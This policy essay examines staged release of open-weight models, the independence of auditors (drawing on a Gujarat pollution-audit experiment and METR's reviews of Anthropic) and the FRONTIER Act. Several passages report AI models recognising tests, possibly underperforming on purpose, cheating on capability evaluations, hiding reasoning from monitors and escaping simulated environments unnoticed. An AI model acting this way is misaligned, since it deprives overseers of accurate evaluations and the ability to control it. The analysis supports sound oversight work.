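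These scores also don't measure the worst case, because a user could train Kimi K3.1 Pro on hacking again. *Deep Ignorance* gives little reason to expect the model to put up much resistance, since the models in that paper had never learned the material.

### Releasing the model in stages

A developer that isn't sure whether a model is safe to publish can widen access a little at a time. Thinking Machines proposes several stages before publication.

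| Stage | What it can reveal | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders use the model through the developer's service | Which systems it can break, while there is time to repair them | Yes, by ending access |
| Vetted defenders retrain it on the developer's computers | How useful it can become for defence, and how much retraining adds to its abilities | Yes, if the weights stay there |
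| Vetted researchers examine its internal workings | How easily its safeguards fail, and how dangerous it could become | Only if no copy leaks |
| The public uses a monitored service | How real users try to misuse it | Yes, by ending access |
| Anyone downloads the weights | What people do without supervision, where anyone can observe it | No |

Anthropic used the first of these stages for Claude Mythos Preview, giving a small group of trusted organisations early access so they could prepare their defences. Retraining on the developer's computers gives customers much of the benefit of open weights, while the developer can still monitor what they do and stop them. Thinking Machines runs such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in recommending this approach.

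At each stage, the company would choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports, so publication would not be automatic. A model that it holds back today might become safe to publish later, once defenders have caught up. The company admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. Until it does, the plan leaves a lot to the judgment of people who also want to launch a product. A regulator could make the plan firmer by setting conditions for publication in advance, such as that the model has passed a retraining test and that defenders have used it for 60 days.

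Moonshot has released its recent models in two stages, but close together. It offered Kimi K3 through its own service for 11 days before publishing the weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12. CAISI and AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 four days before its weights came out. Because of the way Moonshot was hosting the model, they could run only some of their tests, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rested on ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error than usual. AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 appeared on 8 December, almost five weeks after the weights. Releasing a model in stages helps only if testers have enough time and access to finish before the weights are published.

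Even in a long monitored stage, the developer learns only from people willing to use the model while it is watching, and a careful criminal can wait for the download. If a serious problem turns up after publication, the developer can issue a warning and a safer version, but the people who want the dangerous version will keep it. Publishing therefore requires stronger evidence than any earlier stage, even though monitored use is no longer a good guide to how people will use the model.

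### Why a reassuring result can be wrong

A test can fail to find a dangerous ability because the testers did not try hard enough. AISI thinks its July figures slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to adapt its methods to them. Attackers who keep a downloaded model can go on adapting their methods to it for years.

The tests can also be too easy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and the tasks could not establish an upper limit on its abilities (METR, 2026). METR still judged, based partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A standard should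 treat such a result as "limit not found" and not as a pass.

Lack of time makes both problems worse. Some testers told Axios that developers were giving them far less time to study models before release, while the cost of the computing they need was rising (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

A test can also overstate a model's abilities if the model finds a loophole in the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. Before failing a model, testers should read the records of its successful attempts to see how it succeeded.

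Models that recognise tests are a harder problem, because they might act more safely than in ordinary use or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task. In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI systems were weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives figures from the underlying research. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

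A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily change its behaviour. Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that awareness of a test influenced a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody knows how far to discount a good result. According to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much awareness of testing in early versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

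Reading a model's reasoning is one way to catch it behaving differently in a test, but this is becoming less reliable because newer models can do more without writing anything down, which leaves testers less to read. When AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve would take such a student about six minutes.

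AISI also asked models to break out of simulated test environments while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

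*Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends stronger safeguards after release, among other measures, for models that recognise tests. Such safeguards are mostly unavailable for open-weight models, so a mistaken pass is more serious for them. Retraining gives testers a partial check, because a model that has been holding back may stop once they train it to succeed at the task. This works better for measuring hidden abilities than for predicting how the model will behave when nobody is watching.

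Finally, some dangers appear only when people connect the model to tools that did not exist when it was tested. The developer of a closed model can retest it with each new tool and restrict what customers may connect. For an open-weight model, the regulator has to allow for later tools in advance by requiring a margin below the limit. If better tools doubled a model's success rate at some attack every year (an invented rate), a model that started at a quarter of the limit would reach it in two years. That margin would be too small for weights that people might still be using in 2030. Nobody knows the real rate, but AISI could estimate it by retesting old open-weight models each year with the newest tools.

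### What outsiders can learn from published weights

Most outside testers of a closed model can only send it requests and read the replies, which is called black-box testing. Apollo Research (2026) argues that such tests were a useful first check, but that models' awareness of being tested increasingly undermines them as tests for whether a model deceives people. Looking at the model's internal activity could help, but a tester needs the weights or the developer's cooperation to do it. Anthropic's figure of 43% came from looking inside its own models, so outsiders without that access can't check it.

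Once a model's weights are published, anyone with enough hardware can examine its internal workings. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) examined Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, and found internal signals that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. The work did not require Meta's permission. Outsiders can also retrain an open-weight model and run it as many times as they can afford. Thinking Machines points out that people understand how easily refusals fail only because researchers could study open weights directly.

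Even when developers publish a model's weights, they often keep the training data private, so an outsider may be unable to confirm that a developer filtered out dangerous material, or to rule out that the model had seen the test questions before. Maier (2026) also noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's scores until the weights came out.

By then it was too late to use the answer in deciding whether to publish. A regulator can fix this by requiring open-weight developers to give the weights to a secure government laboratory some weeks before publication. These developers have little commercial reason to object, since they are about to publish the weights anyway. A developer that keeps its weights private has much more to lose from a leak, so testers may have to work on the company's own computers.

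## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditors

In most proposals for AI audits, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that reports bad news may lose the client, so it has a reason to play down the result, and even a good test is then of little use. Accountants, credit-rating agencies and factory inspectors have the same conflict of interest. Governments have mostly responded with rules on disclosure and qualifications, but one Indian state let economists test stronger remedies in a randomised experiment.

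### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The scheme had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports.

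Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found the system "largely corrupted" all the same. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

With the regulator's help, the researchers randomly picked about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and changed the arrangement for them. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, whom the plant had to accept. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges turned up unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year,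 the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Auditors reported that 93% of the plants that kept the old arrangement were within the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat checks found 59% over it. Auditors reported 73% of the plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the repeat checks found only 19% in that range. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

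The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants it had been assigned to, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the experiment. Some false reporting remained, since auditors under the new rules still put 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

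The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut theirs. They had good reason to, since the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit and had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Accurate reports would probably have reduced emissions much less if nobody had acted on them.

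The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed, although the researchers found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year in profit from a client and expects to keep that client for five more years if the reports are friendly. An unfavourable report then costs the auditor $15 million. If a false report has a 20% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the auditor a licence worth $40 million, lying costs $8 million on average and is still more profitable. If someone other than the client assigns the auditors, a friendly report no longer wins any work, and the same 20% chance of exposure makes honesty more profitable unless the client offers a bribe of more than $8 million.

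Duflo and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to other sectors. A frontier AI developer is very different from a small dye works, and its auditor is more likely to give it the benefit of the doubt than to invent data. But the experiment matters for AI because it is strong evidence that certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence, all in place in Gujarat before 2009, did not stop auditors from telling the regulator what their clients wanted it to hear.

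### Factory auditors and the PIP breast implants

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. As in Gujarat, auditors reported fewer violations when the factory itself paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when an individual auditor had been to the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. The auditors weren't assigned at random, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The findings are still useful because they concern trained people making judgments on site, which is closer to an AI audit than taking a reading from a chimney.

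An auditor can also fail because the rules don't require it to look. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Roughly 300,000 women in dozens of countries received its implants. PIP's notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined its business records or had the implants tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before each visit. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants ruptured unusually often.

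Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take the necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. Whether patients could claim damages from a careless certifier depended on each country's law, the court said. German courts rejected Schmitt's claim, while an appeal court in Paris found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The EU's newer device regulation requires an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

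AI audits need a counterpart to reading the invoices, such as comparing a company's list of safeguards with its records of where they were running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats by contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An outsider who tested Claude through the ordinary public service would probably have found the filters working, but someone who checked the records could have found the gap much sooner. A law on AI audits should therefore specify such checks, because an auditor who does only what the law requires may otherwise leave them out.

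### How much the auditor sees

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much auditors have to take on trust. At Level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At Level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. They take still less on trust at Level 3, and less again at Level 4, where they could rule out any serious deception by the company. The paper recommends Level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as the next goal for the leading developers.

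The non-public information could include a model's internals, its training process, how the company divides its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. A 2025 experiment at Anthropic suggests that such access matters. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests, did not. Four teams are too few to give a success rate, but regulators should be wary of any certificate based only on sending a model requests.

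Published weights give everyone part of this access, but they don't let outsiders read the minutes of the meeting that approved the release or see the results of the company's own tests. An open-weight developer therefore still needs an auditor to check its claims about its own internal practices.

The length of an audit should depend on how fast its subject changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance at regular intervals, return after a new release or a serious incident, and use automatic tools to monitor settings that change daily. A published weights file does not change, so it needs no daily monitoring.

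### The FRONTIER Act's rules for auditors

The FRONTIER Act sets different independence rules for compliance auditors and independent verification organisations (IVOs). The text before the U.S. House of Representatives bars a developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the work, but the payment can't depend on the results. Nothing prevents the developer from hiring a different auditor the following year because it disliked the report.

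Even the ban on financial interests will need interpretation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. If the sale goes ahead, an auditing firm's pension fund could own a few shares through an index fund, and a strict reading of the ban might disqualify the firm.

An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole. The under secretary for AI security would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing the IVO's funding sources. But the developer would still choose and hire its IVO. An IVO that earned most of its income from a few AI developers would hardly be independent of the industry, even if it disclosed this.

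The bill is stronger on access. A very large developer would have to give its IVO access to unredacted records, systems and staff on request, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing. The developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report.

The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence for reasons including departing from the plan that won it the licence, losing its independence, and verifying models that turn out to carry too much risk. An IVO could keep its licence after a bad outcome if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That exception is fair, but it gives an IVO a reason to list every conceivable weakness in every report to protect its licence. Developers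 and officials would then have to work out which warnings the IVO meant seriously.

The bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that an IVO caused through wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The definition of wilful misconduct comes from the law that protects makers of emergency vaccines, and it requires an intent to achieve a wrongful purpose. Suppose an IVO skipped half its tests to save money and passed a model that criminals then used to do $5 billion of damage to hospitals' computers. The hospitals could not sue the IVO if nobody was hurt, and if patients died, their families would have to prove wilful misconduct, for which carelessness is not enough.

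There is a reasonable case for giving auditors some protection from liability. No auditor could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and few insurers would cover it. Unlimited liability would keep careful firms out of the business and would hardly deter small firms that would go bankrupt after the first few claims anyway. A legislature could instead cap an auditor's liability at some multiple of its fees and require it to carry insurance up to that amount. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends legal protection for auditors, but only for those who follow established good practice, and without leaving a gap in liability.

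Lawsuits also bring out evidence. Under the bill, a victim could not demand documents until the IVO has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. Reports that IVOs send to the government would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The developer would give the public a redacted copy, but after a disaster, outsiders might find it as hard to learn what the certifier knew as researchers did with Europe's medical devices.

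### Which remedies from Gujarat are missing

| Remedy in Gujarat | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the auditor | No, the developer hires one | No, the developer hires any licensed IVO |
| A flat fee from a common pool | No, the developer pays, though not according to the result | No, though regulations must cover funding and conflicts of interest |
| Random, unannounced repeat checks | None | Only if the under secretary orders another assessment |
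| Higher pay for greater accuracy | No | No, but an IVO can lose its licence for poor work |

The bill relies mainly on licensing, qualifications and disclosure, an arrangement similar to Gujarat's before the experiment. Gujarat's auditors became more truthful without facing any new lawsuits, so repeat checks may be a good substitute for liability. But the bill rules out most lawsuits and doesn't require any repeat checks.

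Congress could fix much of this with small amendments. Developers would pay a levy, based on their size, into a fund. The under secretary would assign each developer an IVO from the licensed list and pay the IVO a fixed fee from the fund. A developer could object to an IVO on stated grounds, such as a connection with a competitor, but couldn't choose the replacement.

Even without an amendment, the under secretary could make repeat checks routine, because the power to order extra assessments covers ones that "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Announcing that a random fifth of assessments would be repeated each year would give every IVO a reason to take care. The order should name a different organisation to do the repeat assessment, since the text doesn't clearly prevent the original IVO from checking itself.

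Repeat checks are easier for open-weight models, because a second laboratory can run the same test without the developer's help or knowledge. For a closed model, the regulator would have to require the developer to keep a copy of the exact version the auditor tested, along with its filters.

Some of what an IVO does is harder to repeat. Two laboratories should get about the same figure for soot in a chimney, but competent IVOs could disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that developers don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If so, a repeat check on a loss-of-control assessment would mostly show how far experts disagree.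 That is worth knowing, but punishing an auditor for it would be unfair. A regulator could start with results that other people can reproduce, such as scores on hacking tasks, and leave broader judgments out of any accuracy bonus.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with the evaluation nonprofit METR is among the closest existing things to an outside audit of a frontier developer, though no law requires the arrangement.

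Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models the company had by 15 July. Its argument about misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, consists of eight main claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

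METR's response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publishing it.

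Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A brief certificate such as "Low risk, confirmed by METR" would have been accurate but would have hidden most of this. A verdict that depends on a model's limited capability becomes less reliable with every new model, whereas one that depended on good safeguards might last longer. A regulator should therefore require auditors to state which facts their conclusion depends on, so that others can tell when it is out of date.

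Anthropic's internal report also contained examples that the public version left out, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the cuts, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the episode is a good reason to have an outsider read the full version.

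METR's access has since grown. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. The company can still require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

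Two documents that METR published on 5 November, on the risk that AI will take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control, show what greater access can achieve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This is a serious disagreement, and outsiders probably could not have reached that finding from public evidence alone. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research since its previous report, so an auditor would need to record which version it was applying.

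In METR's companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

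The October review had no redactions and the November assessment had many, although Anthropic had given up its veto in between. One reason is that an auditor who works inside a company learns far more that the company needs to hide from competitors than one who reads a single report. Greater access therefore tends to improve the auditor's judgment but make it harder for the public to check. One remedy is to send the full report to a public authority. No such authority reviews the redactions in METR's reports, but the FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary read an IVO's unredacted report and rule within 30 days on whether a redaction in the public copy went too far.

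### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority there that the company couldn't take away. As evidence of closeness, he cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He suggests that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

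METR's record partly answers the charge that it is too close to the companies it reviews. METR (2026), a May review of Anthropic's February report, concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. A captured auditor would probably not have published that, or the November finding about the early-warning threshold. But nobody knows how many other doubts a less friendly reviewer would have raised, because nobody has repeated METR's work with the same access. The Gujarat researchers had repeat checks that let them answer that kind of question.

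Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's stated criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company they evaluate or depending on it, but Anthropic still decides which evaluators get access and on what terms. As a result, METR's access has been unusually varied. For METR (2025), a pilot review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models, METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), it again had an unredacted report and other materials. For the October review of misalignment, it had only the internal report. A legal right of access would prevent a company from restricting an auditor's access after an unwelcome finding. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, since the agreement for the October review predated its offer of wider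 access.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside large banks. The working conditions are similar, but bank supervisors have a regulator's legal powers, and the bank can't remove them.

### Finding enough auditors and protecting secrets

Compulsory audits would need many more people than METR's six. To use invented numbers, if six very large developers each needed ten full-time assessors and 15 smaller ones each needed two, the audits would take 90 people, or 108 if a fifth of the work were repeated. That is very few compared with accountancy, but they would be hard to recruit because most people who understand how to test frontier models work for the companies that make them, which can usually pay more than a nonprofit.

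The rules that protect auditors' independence make the shortage worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a cooling-off period for anyone moving between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction. This prevents people from auditing recent colleagues or a company they are about to join, but it keeps out some of the best-qualified candidates. A sensible compromise might be to let former employees audit other companies immediately, but not the company they left until the period ends.

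Auditors can also divide the work. For example, an accounting firm could examine who approved a release while biologists tested the model. Anthropic is using SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists if it remained fully responsible and the specialists met the same conflict-of-interest rules.

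Large consultancies have the staff for this work but also have conflicts of interest. Accenture, for example, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude, so it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. American law restricts the other services that an accounting firm may sell to a public company it audits, partly because a firm hoping for consulting fees might audit less strictly. The under secretary would need a similar rule for IVOs, which would probably exclude some of the few firms able to grow quickly.

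The bill's timetable doesn't handle a shortage of IVOs well. The first licence for an IVO would set the same one-year deadline for every very large developer. If that IVO could take only two clients and no other had qualified by then, the remaining developers would be legally required to hire an IVO when none was available. It would be better to start the duty when the licensed IVOs had enough capacity for everyone. The bill does require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, so Congress would at least learn of a shortage.

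Every additional auditor is also another possible source of leaks. An IVO with five clients might hold some of the most valuable secrets of five rival companies, which would make it an attractive target for spies. The bill lets a developer require its compliance auditor to read documents on the premises, and lets the developer limit copying and note-taking. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. This keeps the secrets in one place, but a company can usually see which files people open on its computers, so a company that wanted to deceive its auditors would know where they were looking. Restrictions on copying also make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work, so developers should have to preserve unchanged copies of whatever the auditors examined.

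*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, or having an AI system analyse it and give the auditors a summary. The second option would avoid much of the argument about secrecy if the auditors could trust the AI system, but the company under audit may well have built it.

### Checking the auditors' work

Someone also has to judge whether the auditors are any good. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses as its model the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board decides who may audit public companies in the United States, investigates auditors and fines them. Companies still pay their auditors, however, so the basic conflict of interest remains. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had told Congress that companies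 should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not agree.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would supervise the IVOs, and panels of experts would advise on granting and revoking licences. The fines in the bill's chapter on verification apply to developers, so the main sanction against a careless IVO would be to revoke its licence. Officials may hesitate to do that if only two or three IVOs exist and each has clients that are legally required to use one. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a temporary ban on new clients, would be easier to use.

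The supervisor also needs a way to identify bad auditors before a disaster happens. In theoretical work that Duflo and colleagues mention, the economist David Rahman proposes that whoever employs a monitor should sometimes secretly change the thing being monitored and see whether the monitor reports it. This would be impractical with a factory's emissions but fairly easy with AI. A government laboratory could take an open-weight model, train a dangerous ability or a hidden objective into it, and include it among the models that IVOs examine without telling them which one it was. An IVO that missed several planted faults would lose work or part of its fee, and the under secretary could publish each organisation's score.

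Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's new position at Anthropic that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Planting faults in a government-owned model would test an auditor's expertise directly. It would be a weaker test of independence, because the auditor would have no client to please, so the repeat checks on real clients would still be necessary.

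## Acting on a failed test and on models changed after release

Gujarat's regulator could cut off the water or electricity of a factory that polluted too much, so an honest audit could have consequences. An AI regulator can similarly order the developer of a closed model to switch it off. Nobody can switch off published weights, so the consequences of a failed test depend heavily on whether the failure is found before or after publication.

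### What can follow from a failed test

| Consequence | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the result | Warns customers and embarrasses the developer | Warns users and defenders, but also tells attackers which model to download |
| Required fixes | The developer repairs the model or its filters and takes the test again | The developer can publish a safer version, but the old one still works |
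| Limited access | Only vetted customers can use the model | Works on services that obey the law, but not on private copies |
| Refusal of market access | The developer can't offer the model in that country | The law can stop sales, hosting and open business use |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | The official download disappears, but existing copies remain |

The export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 show several of these working on closed models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed the controls after researchers found that users could bypass the models' guardrails. The department lifted the controls once Anthropic had agreed to add safeguards.

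The AI Security Institute's December tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro could not have led to anything like that, because the model's weights had been public for almost five weeks. Late results can still help defenders decide what to repair first. A regulator should publish a failing result quickly, but hold back details of what the model can break until the makers of the affected software have had time to fix it.

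The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). No developer can keep that ability over copies on other people's computers, so extending the duty to those copies would in effect ban publishing the weights of any covered model, while limiting it to the developer's own computers would leave the copies unaffected.

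*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a broader draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

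### Whether a ban on published weights can work

MacCarthy argues that mandatory safety reviews have no force unless the government bans models that fail them. For the opposing view, he quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that people share published weights around the world within minutes. Peng says an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download them.

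MacCarthy replies that users have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on servers from companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He adds that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child pornography even though some people ignore the law. Driving a model underground would make it much less attractive to ordinary users.

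Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file takes about two minutes to copy over a 100-gigabit link between data centres, three and a half hours over a one-gigabit office connection, and a day and a half over a 100-megabit home line. No court works that fast, so Peng is right that a ban can't stop the copying.

Running the model is harder. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 20 H100s. A practical set-up might use 24, which would cost $72 an hour at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. A criminal gang can afford that, but it needs somebody willing to rent it the chips.

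A patient user could instead run the model much more slowly from the ordinary memory or disk of a cheaper server. At ten tokens a second (an invented speed), processing the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for each simulated attack would take nearly four months. The real delay would be shorter, because models read text faster than they write it. But a 3,000-token answer about growing a virus would take only five minutes. Scarce hardware therefore hinders a hacking agent far more than it hinders someone who needs a few pages of advice.

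Small models don't need rented hardware. A model with 20 billion parameters, compressed as tightly as Kimi K3, would take up about 11 gigabytes and could run on a good gaming computer. The most capable open-weight models are currently large, but developers keep achieving the same abilities with smaller ones, so a ban will become increasingly hard to enforce through hardware.

Cloud companies are also less useful as enforcers than MacCarthy suggests. They can easily stop offering a banned model as a ready-made service. But a customer who rents servers and loads a renamed copy of it looks much like any other customer, unless the company inspects private data or asks large renters what they are running.

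A ban would probably reduce use a good deal, as MacCarthy expects, but mostly among people who obey the law. It would therefore do little to stop criminals who want help with an attack, and it would take a useful tool away from law-abiding companies. But even if only ordinary companies obeyed it, a ban would prevent many accidents in which agents break into systems nobody asked them to attack, because companies running thousands of agents are a large part of that problem.

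### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model by its developer. To do so, the secretary would have to find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", not just that it failed a test, and give the facts and reasons in writing. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives defines such a risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be years away.

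If the secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. Without published methods, the secretary has less to prove, so Congress should require publication. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises a related objection to three November proposals from California and Congress. It warns that a law can authorise a shutdown without anyone knowing what evidence should trigger it or whether the procedure works.

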